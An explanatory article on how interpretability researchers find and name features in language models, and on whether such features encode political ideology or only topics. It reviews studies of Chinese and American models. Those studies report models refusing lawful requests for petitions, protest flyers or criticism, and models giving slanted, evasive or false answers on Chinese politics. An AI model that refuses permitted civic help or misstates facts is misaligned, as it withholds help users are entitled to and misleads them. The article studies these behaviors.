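# Ideological features in language models: how they are found and how they are told apart from features for political topics

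## What is a feature, and when would one count as ideological?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Engineers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer users, which is called post-training. The model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers usually analyze them in terms of features, which are directions in the numbers that people can give a meaning, such as "Hong Kong" or "legal language".

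Researchers who compared Chinese and American models have reported a "CCP alignment" feature (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party) in Alibaba's Qwen models and an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama. If those names are right, each model learned a political outlook in training, and outsiders can locate it, measure it, and strengthen or weaken it. But the names could be wrong. A feature might represent only a topic, such as Taiwan or the US Constitution, and the slant might come from how the model has learned to answer whenever that topic comes up. Deciding between these readings requires some knowledge of how researchers find and name features.

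### Activations and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. These lists pass through a few dozen layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is made of neurons, units that each compute one number. Both parts add their results to each token's list, which is called the residual stream. Activations are the values of the residual stream or the neurons on a particular text. By the middle of the model, attention can have brought information about the whole question "Is Taiwan a country?" into the list for its question mark.

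A list of 4,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, just as a list of two numbers can be treated as a point on a sheet of paper. Interpretability researchers mostly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the distance along the direction gives the concept's strength. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the best-known example, which comes from Word2vec, a small word-prediction network from 2013. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Similar sums work for "uncle" and "aunt", so the space has something like a gender direction.

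Finding directions one pair of words at a time is slow. Reading each neuron as one concept is quicker but gave poor results for years. One neuron in an early image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to encode than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another and have to overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that encode five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 stands for "dog", and A at 1 with B at 0.5 stands for "apple". The overlap causes interference, so if "dog" and "heart" are both present, their activations may add up to something that looks like "apple".

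### The sparse autoencoder

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first, which stays frozen meanwhile. This second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Writing x for the activation, the version that keeps a fixed number of features works like this:

Encode, and keep few: z = TopK(x·W_enc + b_enc)

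Decode: x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The list z has one number for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x, usually by reducing the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖². Row i of W_dec is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction when active.

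Other versions replace the fixed k with a penalty that grows with the sum of the numbers in z. Grindrod explains that some such limit is necessary because a network this wide could otherwise copy its input straight to its output.

In a toy example, a model's activations have only three numbers, and the dictionary has four features. For simplicity, each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder vector, and all offsets are zero.

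- "Taiwan": (1, 0, 0)
- "legal language": (0, 1, 0)
- "question": (0, 0, 1)
- "Hong Kong": (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Four directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, and here "Hong Kong" overlaps with "Taiwan" and "question". Suppose a sentence about Taiwan's position in international law gives x = (3, 2, 0.1). Multiplying x by each direction, number by number, and adding the products gives 3 for "Taiwan", 2 for "legal language", 0.1 for "question" and 1.88 for "Hong Kong", which the sentence never mentions. With k = 2, the SAE keeps only the two largest values, which removes the false reading for "Hong Kong" and leaves z = (3, 2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 3·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0), which differs from x only in the third number, by 0.1.

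Real dictionaries are much bigger. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, worked with 36,864 features from one layer of a small model, and dictionaries for large models run to millions. (The crosscoder, a tool for comparing two models, is an SAE with one dictionary for both.)

The encoder and decoder of a feature coincide in the toy case but can differ in a real SAE. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore treat a feature as a pair. Its encoder column reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active, and its decoder row writes into the stream when it is. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that features tied to particular input words were common in the early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. The share of features that push toward particular output words was near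 zero at the start and more than half in the last layer. Either the encoder or the decoder could carry a political meaning. For example, a feature might become active on texts about Taiwan regardless of their political stance and still push the output toward one government's vocabulary.

### How a feature gets its name

Training an SAE produces tens of thousands of numbered features without names, so researchers use another language model to name them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and kept the 16 passages on which each feature was most active. GPT5-mini then wrote a short description of each feature from its passages, under instructions to be concise "but not too vague". Some labels were specific, such as one for the verb "click" in software instructions. But another, for short identifier-like tokens, covers file extensions, the M in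 "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The researchers had GPT5-mini describe every feature, whether or not its passages had much in common.

A detection score measures how well a label predicts which passages activate a feature. A judge, again a language model, gets the label and a mix of passages, and has to sort those that activate the feature from those that don't. The score is the share it sorts correctly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% accuracy against random text. Its labels describe single neurons, but the same test works for SAE features.

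Comparing a feature's passages with random text is a weak test of a political label. Suppose a feature responds to any discussion of Taiwan's status, but its 16 strongest passages come from Chinese state media, because those outlets discuss the matter constantly and in stock phrases. A labelling model could reasonably write "Chinese government position on Taiwan". Random passages hardly ever mention Taiwan, so a judge with this label would sort nearly all of them correctly, and the label would score about as well as the more accurate "Taiwan's status". Only passages that discuss Taiwan from a different viewpoint could lower the score.

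Labels of this kind also leave out what a feature does to the output. Liu and Deng's main complaint is that a description drawn from activating passages is a correlation and doesn't show what would change if the feature were absent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives an example involving a neuron rather than an SAE feature. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

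Feature labels can also be vague. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, closer inspection showed that a feature labeled "God" might fire on any loosely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no visible connection. A feature labeled "CCP" could likewise fire on Chinese politics, communism, or just official prose.

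### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry particular information, such as whether a text favours Taiwanese independence. In the crudest version, which Astral Codex Ten describes, researchers average the activations from many texts about cats and take the direction from zero to that average as the "cat" direction. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether the model uses it.

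Steering tests for an effect by changing the activation while the model runs:

x' = x + α·s_max·d

Here d is the feature's decoder vector, s_max is the highest activation that researchers recorded for the feature on a sample of text, and α is a strength they choose. The s_max term puts features on a common scale, since one feature may peak at 5 and another at 80. In the toy model, if "Taiwan" has an s_max of 8 and α is 0.5, x moves from (3, 2, 0.1) to (7, 2, 0.1). A negative α moves x in the opposite direction.

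Ablation is a milder intervention that removes only the feature's current contribution, which leaves (0, 2, 0.1) in the toy model. Liu and Deng used it to check their predictions in Google's Gemma-2-9B and in Llama-3.1-8B. They picked features whose decoder vectors pointed clearly at some output word and ablated them one at a time. This changed the model's raw score for the word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating other features of matched size, active at the same position, changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

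In a famous demonstration of steering, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude and raised its activation so far that the model talked about nothing else and described itself as the bridge. Grindrod cautions that getting a visible result takes activation levels the feature would not normally reach, and that steering this strongly often breaks the model. A striking steering result is therefore good evidence that a direction can produce some output, but weaker evidence that it does so in normal use.

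### The dispute over the unit

The case for dictionaries depends on the belief that single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which several researchers disputed in the autumn of 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the field's founding examples. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed outline that both share. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

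He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. His Trump neuron, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Donald Trump.

Cammarata's own 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, a round-up of the reactions, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the old model from the 2023 project. The change is still very large on that model, where the new tools find one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

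Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

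According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him.

The question about political features still applies whichever side is right, because a neuron also has texts that activate it and a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" and finds that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. A neuron labeled "Chinese government position on Taiwan" would need the same scrutiny as a dictionary feature with that label.

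### Three things a "political" feature might be

Taiwan's status makes a good test because governments disagree about it publicly and in set phrases. Beijing's official line is that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Taipei's is that the Republic of China, Taiwan's formal name, is already a sovereign state. Washington acknowledges Beijing's position without endorsing it, keeps unofficial ties with Taipei and calls for a peaceful settlement. Suppose a user asks a model "Is Taiwan a country?" and researchers see a feature with a political-sounding label become strongly active.

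A feature may be a topic feature, one that responds to a subject whatever anyone says about it. A feature for Taiwan's status would be active on Beijing's statements, a pro-independence pamphlet and a neutral encyclopedia entry about diplomatic recognition. Steering it upward while the model writes a recipe would make the model mention Taiwan's status in the recipe. Steering it downward might make the model stray from the user's question and talk about countries in general.

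A framing feature responds to, or produces, one political view of a subject and not the rival views. A feature for Beijing's position would be active on talk of "reunification" and "separatist forces" and inactive on the pamphlet. Steering it upward would move the answer to the user's question toward Beijing's position, and steering it downward would remove that slant while leaving the model able to discuss the island in detail. The definition applies to any country's position, so a feature that produced only Washington's careful wording would also be a framing feature, and a label such as "American exceptionalism" has to meet the same standard as "CCP alignment".

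The feature may also have little to do with Taiwan. It could be a response-control feature, which governs how the model answers. Refusal is the familiar example. A refusal feature would become active at the end of the user's question, just before the answer starts, whether the user asked about Taiwan or for bomb-making instructions. Steering it upward would make the model refuse to give the recipe, while steering it downward would make a model that normally refuses answer the question about Taiwan. The content of that answer would depend on everything else the model has learned.

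If features came in pure form, five texts would be enough to sort them:

| Text | Topic feature (Taiwan's status) | Framing feature (Beijing's position) | Response-control feature (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese ministry statement that Taiwan belongs to China | Active | Active | Quiet |
| A speech in Taipei that Taiwan is already sovereign | Active | Quiet | Quiet |
| A Chinese ministry statement that Tibet belongs to China | Quiet | Active only if the feature covers Beijing's territorial claims in general | Quiet |
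| A user's question, "Is Taiwan a country?" | Active | Active if the model is about to give Beijing's answer | Active if the model is about to refuse |
| A user's request for bomb-making instructions | Quiet | Quiet | Active |

The second row does the most to distinguish the three kinds of feature, but a detection score against random text leaves it out. The question users actually ask, in the fourth row, can activate all three kinds, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

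Real features may well not fit the table so neatly. A feature could be active on every text about Taiwan and also push the model toward Beijing's vocabulary. Someone who looked only at its activations would classify it as a topic feature, but it counts as a framing feature because of its effect on the output.

Steering can also make a topic feature look just like a framing feature. If post-training has taught a model to give Beijing's position whenever Taiwan's status comes up, amplifying a pure topic feature for Taiwan's status will make the model bring up the subject and then give that position. In a model without that training, the same steering would make it bring up Taiwan without favoring a particular position. Interpreting steered answers therefore requires knowing how the model answers without steering.

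## Do models from different countries answer political questions differently?

Models from different countries do answer political questions differently, most clearly on China. Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and when they answer, they more often repeat the Chinese government's position. The difference looks larger or smaller depending on the language of the question and who decides what counts as a neutral answer. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), which compared models from six countries for the evaluation company Vals AI, describes the answer to its title question as complicated.

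### Four kinds of non-neutral answer

The simplest way for a model to avoid a neutral answer is to refuse. A model can also answer but omit what the user most needed to know. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked a Chinese model about internet censorship in China. It replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A model can also give false information. Another answer in their collection described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

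A slanted answer follows the official line but doesn't have to contain anything false. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how three Chinese chatbots compared Chinese and Western democracy. All three praised China's "whole-process people's democracy" as superior, in nearly the same words no matter how the testers phrased the question.

A model can avoid a question and state a political position in the same reply. The Decoder describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked Chinese models whether Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, held a Chinese identity card. Instead of answering, the models responded that Taiwan is part of China and has no president of its own.

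A response-control feature inside a model could produce a refusal on its own, but a slanted answer also requires the model to have learned the official content.

### Refusals

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions. Most of the models were from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model the full set in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

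They also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, which lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan, the model that refused most, was within the American range at 8%. Few people would dispute this standard, but it doesn't measure slant, because an answer that called Gao Yu an arrested journalist and then defended the arrest would pass. The refusal count also missed long, polite evasions because it relied on keywords and a limit of 100 characters.

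To check whether the Chinese models were simply worse, or built for users with other interests, Pan and Xu tested 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese models refused much less often on these, and the gap with the American models narrowed. Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese regulation explains much of the remaining difference, but caution that their study is observational and can't establish a cause. Some refusals seem to result from accidental associations. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

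When models from different countries answer differently, the cause may be some other difference between the models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, therefore kept the request the same and changed the place. In their main experiment, an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The citizen either supports or opposes a government policy, and wants either to organize other people or only to write up a personal opinion. The setting is China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. With 18 policy topics, that makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216 requests. For instance, a request about tax reform names Suzhou and Chongqing in one version, Toronto and Vancouver in another, and the fictional Pinehill and Lakeside in the third.

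In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi, from Moonshot AI, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when a user made the same request about Chinese cities, it referred them to official channels. The four American models also refused requests about China more often, at 22.9%, and refused almost none of the others.

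The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organizing people than on whether it opposed the government. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government, and 41.7% of requests to write criticism of it without organizing anyone. This is evidence against the idea that a single framing feature for Beijing's position produces the refusals, because such a feature would be unlikely to make a model refuse to organize support for the government. A response-control feature for political organizing fits these results better.

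The Chinese models refuse some requests for criticism even though most of them can recognize that it doesn't mobilize anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests rather than carry them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the pieces of criticism as not mobilizing anyone. Doubao, from ByteDance, refused even to classify most of the requests about organizing in China.

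Two AI reviewers coded whether each reply was a refusal, and they closely agreed with human coders on a sample of 480. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that Chinese models are especially cautious about politics in general. On a separate set of harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider than on comparable non-political crimes. But shuffling the country labels among the eight models produces a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini.

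American models' reluctance about China is part of a wider pattern. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers at the body that reviews Meta's content decisions tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. They asked in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. On average the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages hide large differences:

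| Model | Refused, permissive governments | Refused, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The two DeepSeek models had similar results to Llama and Gemini 3 Pro on this test, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more often than any of them. Claude sometimes explained that it doesn't make such flyers about any political leader, but it wrote all five that the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

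The Board defines refusal more broadly than Pan and Xu do. It also counted flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral as refusals, because the user had asked for criticism. An AI classifier applied these rules and matched human reviewers 97% of the time.

The Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Models may have absorbed a government's speech laws or learned to be careful wherever protest is dangerous. Neither explanation fits Taiwan well, since it is a free society. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive governments. Learned caution about Taiwan as a topic could explain these refusals, even if the model favors neither side.

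### Slanted answers

Counting refusals misses much of how recent Chinese models respond to political topics. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still often refuses on these topics, but that other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead. They don't always endorse them, though. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers.

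Ozerov's scale for "pro-China lean" runs from −1 to +1, with mixed answers scored as zero. An answer leans toward China if it agrees with official positions, if it describes the Chinese government positively, as judged from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or if it sides with government authority on a question of values. Because the standard is openly Western and low scores indicate criticism of China, the least pro-China model is not necessarily the most balanced. Grok 4.7 ranks as the least pro-China model, and DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, ranks as the most.

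The slant also appears in routine tasks that don't ask for an opinion. Some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

In September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha used a different standard, checking whether each answer was balanced, repeated the party's position, dodged the question or refused it. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the benchmark, describes 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. Across six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the share of answers that Aleph Alpha's automatic grader rated as balanced ranged from 17% to 41%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions.

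Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70% for balance and France's Mistral Small scored 92%. Since nearly a third of Claude's answers also fell short, a low score does not by itself show loyalty to Beijing. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and has a commercial interest in making Chinese competitors look bad. But it has published its method and sample answers, so others can check the grading.

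A model's refusal rate can vary widely with the questions it is asked, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing the question set. In *Model Audit*, from the team behind a 2026 *Nature* study of state media, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts, about a third of its rate on Aleph Alpha's questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused a similar share of the same prompts, 23.8%.

Graders can also count refusals, slanted answers and evasive answers together as censored. Interpretic AI, which publishes a version of Qwen3.8-27B altered to remove censorship, put Pan and Xu's questions to the original model in Chinese. According to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive topics (87%) to be censored. Interpretic's model page doesn't name the grader or mention any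 human check. If Ozerov is right that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's seldom refuse, many of those 98 answers were probably slanted or evasive, and the figure can't be compared with Pan and Xu's refusal rates.

Chinese models can also use official language when asked about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), covers Chinese models' answers to questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities elsewhere. On sensitive subjects, roughly a third of Kimi's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek's turned into official Chinese messaging, and some no longer mentioned the country in question. In one of Aleph Alpha's examples, Qwen 3.6 gave a fairly balanced description of censorship in the United States but ended by defending China's internet controls.

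CEIAS concludes that the topic of a question, not the country it concerns, triggers official messaging, whereas Liu and colleagues found that refusals depended heavily on the country. Both results can be true if the two behaviors have different causes inside the model, with refusals tied to China and messaging tied to subjects such as human rights. The tests also differed, since CEIAS asked for information and Liu and colleagues asked for help with activism. Either way, a feature that is active only on Taiwan or Xinjiang can't produce the official phrases in an answer about another country's minorities.

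### Language and setting

Most models in Ozerov's test, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers were also slightly more pro-China in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, than in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Other groups have found the same tendency with other methods. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 answered differently in the two languages. Only GPT-4o Mini scored a perfect 10 out of 10 in both. A perfect score assumes there is a right answer to a question on which governments disagree, so these scores measure inconsistency better than neutrality.

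The *Nature* researchers avoided that problem by comparing each model with itself. They had a judge pick whichever of two answers, one in Chinese and one in English, was more positive about China's leaders and institutions. If language made no difference, the judge should pick the Chinese answer about half the time. Fortune (2026) reports that it did so more often for all four models: 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. These figures don't measure how much more positive the Chinese answers were. In that first round, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, although the later *Model Audit* uses a panel of six models from different companies.

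The language of a request can also change the kind of answer a model gives. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' replies to political requests were deflections, compared with 2% in English. Deflections gave only part of the requested help and either hedged heavily or pointed the user to official channels. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies was 62 percentage points in English but 18 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help raises the gap in Chinese to 32 points. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore have greatly understated how restricted the Chinese-language answers were.

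Pan and Xu also found that every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese. But this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so language doesn't account for the whole gap in their data.

Ozerov suspected that models infer from the language what kind of user they have, and tested this by telling them where they were deployed. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when told that they worked for a company in mainland China than when told that the company was in the United States. Running Chinese models in a harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent, typically reduced both refusals and endorsements of official positions. Requiring a yes or no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and more models began to reason about what answer a tester would expect.

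These differences complicate the search for a political feature. A direction that researchers find using English chat prompts may have little effect on the same model's answers in Chinese or its work as an agent. American models' answers also change with the language, so a Chinese developer's influence isn't necessarily why a feature is more active on Chinese text.

### American models and models from elsewhere

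Ozerov scores answers for agreement with the Chinese government's official positions, but none of these studies does the same for the US government's. There is less evidence about American slant than about Chinese slant, and most of it comes from tests designed for other purposes.

The Oversight Board's study makes the most direct comparison. In one part of the study, the Board asked models yes-or-no questions about whether leaders and institutions had done a good job, whether the user should support them and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. DeepSeek-V3 gave the favourable answer about China in all 60 of its replies, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. R1 gave the favourable answer about Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so it did not favour every government.

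No American model in the study is known to have treated the United States that way. Grok 4 Fast was favourable to American leaders and institutions in one of 31 replies (3%). It was about as harsh on China and Chile, but was favourable to Taiwan's authorities 49% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick recommended supporting authorities in the US, the UK, Chile and Taiwan, often as a matter of civic duty or democratic process. It never recommended supporting any in the five restrictive countries. This looks more like a preference for democracies than a preference for the United States.

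The Board counted warnings to the user as support for the government, so a "favourable" answer here doesn't always express approval. Llama also told users there were no good reasons to protest against several of the restrictive governments. Across all the models, many such answers were warnings, and 57% of the explanations for them mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

When Liu and colleagues tested refusals, the American models refused none of the requests set in democracies outside China, including those set in American cities such as Chicago and Atlanta. They showed no sign of being more restrictive about politics at home, as the Chinese models were about China. But a model could help with every petition and still describe American foreign policy in the US government's terms, which this experiment wasn't designed to detect.

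LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* reports that on human rights in the United States, Grok was closer to the American government and military, while DeepSeek was closer to human rights organizations. LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that sells tools for managing AI risk, splits the answers of Chinese and Western models into individual claims and measures where they agree and disagree, instead of using an AI judge or a prepared neutral answer. The company calls the resulting neutral point "discovered, not decreed", but it depends on which models are compared, and adding several more Chinese or American models could move it.

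Differences within a country can also be large. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then rated how positively each description portrayed its subject. The ratings varied by the model's region and by the language used. American models also disagreed with one another over progressive values, and Chinese models made for users abroad differed from those made for the home market.

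A model's country of origin can be a poor predictor of its answers about China. In Ozerov's ranking, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 leans further toward China than four of the Chinese models do, and three American models, including Gemini 4 Argon, lean further toward China than Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nvidia's American model Nemotron Cascade 2, and attributes this to training examples that DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated.

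## What in training could make their internal features differ?

Aleph Alpha attributes the party line in Nemotron's answers to copied training examples. A government's position can also enter a model through the base model's web text or through post-training. Each of these routes would affect the model's features differently.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) names three possible origins of DeepSeek's censorship, which are the training text, post-training, and a filter applied after the model has produced its answer. A filter would change what users see without changing any internal feature. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to consider this possibility. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of other, mostly Western models, but answers from the version on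 Amazon's cloud service did not. A filter or hidden instructions applied to one version could explain this, as could changes by Amazon to its copy of the model.

### State media in the training text

Base models learn from whatever text their developers can collect, and governments publish a lot of it for free. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media from the web into training data and then into models' answers.

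The researchers started with two sets of articles that they could trace to the Chinese state: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models, for long stretches of the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or party institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

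OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what their models had memorized. They took 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. Three OpenAI models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, reran the test on current models and got much higher rates. American models have evidently learned the wording of Chinese state media, so a feature for that wording would not be surprising in Claude or Llama, and finding one in Qwen would be weak evidence that Qwen favors the Chinese government.

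To see whether such text changes answers, the researchers gave Llama 2 13b, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese, additional pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and a third on general web text. All of them then went through ordinary post-training in English. The researchers compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the model without the extra text. After only 6,400 scripted documents, the retrained model's answer in Chinese was the more favorable of the two almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had smaller effects in the same direction.

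When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted documents replied that China is a democracy, while the version trained on general web text called it an autocratic state. The scripted documents also affected answers in English, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Japanese and Korean share some tokens with Chinese.

Nobody had post-trained these models to praise the Chinese government, so text alone can produce a slant. It's less clear how much slant it produces in a commercial model. The researchers don't know how companies mix their data, and a few thousand documents at the end of training may well have more effect than the same documents scattered through an enormous corpus. They also measured the models' answers, not their activations, so the extra text could have built a new framing feature or made the model more likely to use one it already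 had.

If a slant comes from training text, it should be strongest in the language of that text. In a preregistered test of GPT-3.5, human raters and AI judges both tended to rate answers to Chinese prompts as more favorable to China's government. The human raters, nine research assistants who didn't know which answer came from which language, picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On control questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. The tendency also held for questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

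The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language. The less free a country's press was, the more favorable the models' answers about its government were in that language, compared with English. Messing gives a correlation of −0.89 for current models. A correlation across countries can have other causes, and the researchers accept that each of their results has other possible explanations. For example, people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, even without a government script. The Llama experiment partly answers this objection, because scripted news had a larger effect than general Chinese web text.

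American government text has no comparable advantage. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large volume of text in consistent phrases, in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. English is common in training data and used in many countries. The Gold Report similarly describes Beijing's English-language propaganda as a small part of a much larger pool of English text. An "American exceptionalism" feature could still come from the training text, but ordinary American journalism, speeches and textbooks seem a more likely source than text scripted by the government. Other governments do produce large volumes of text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles, although that number doesn't show how many of them any model has learned from.

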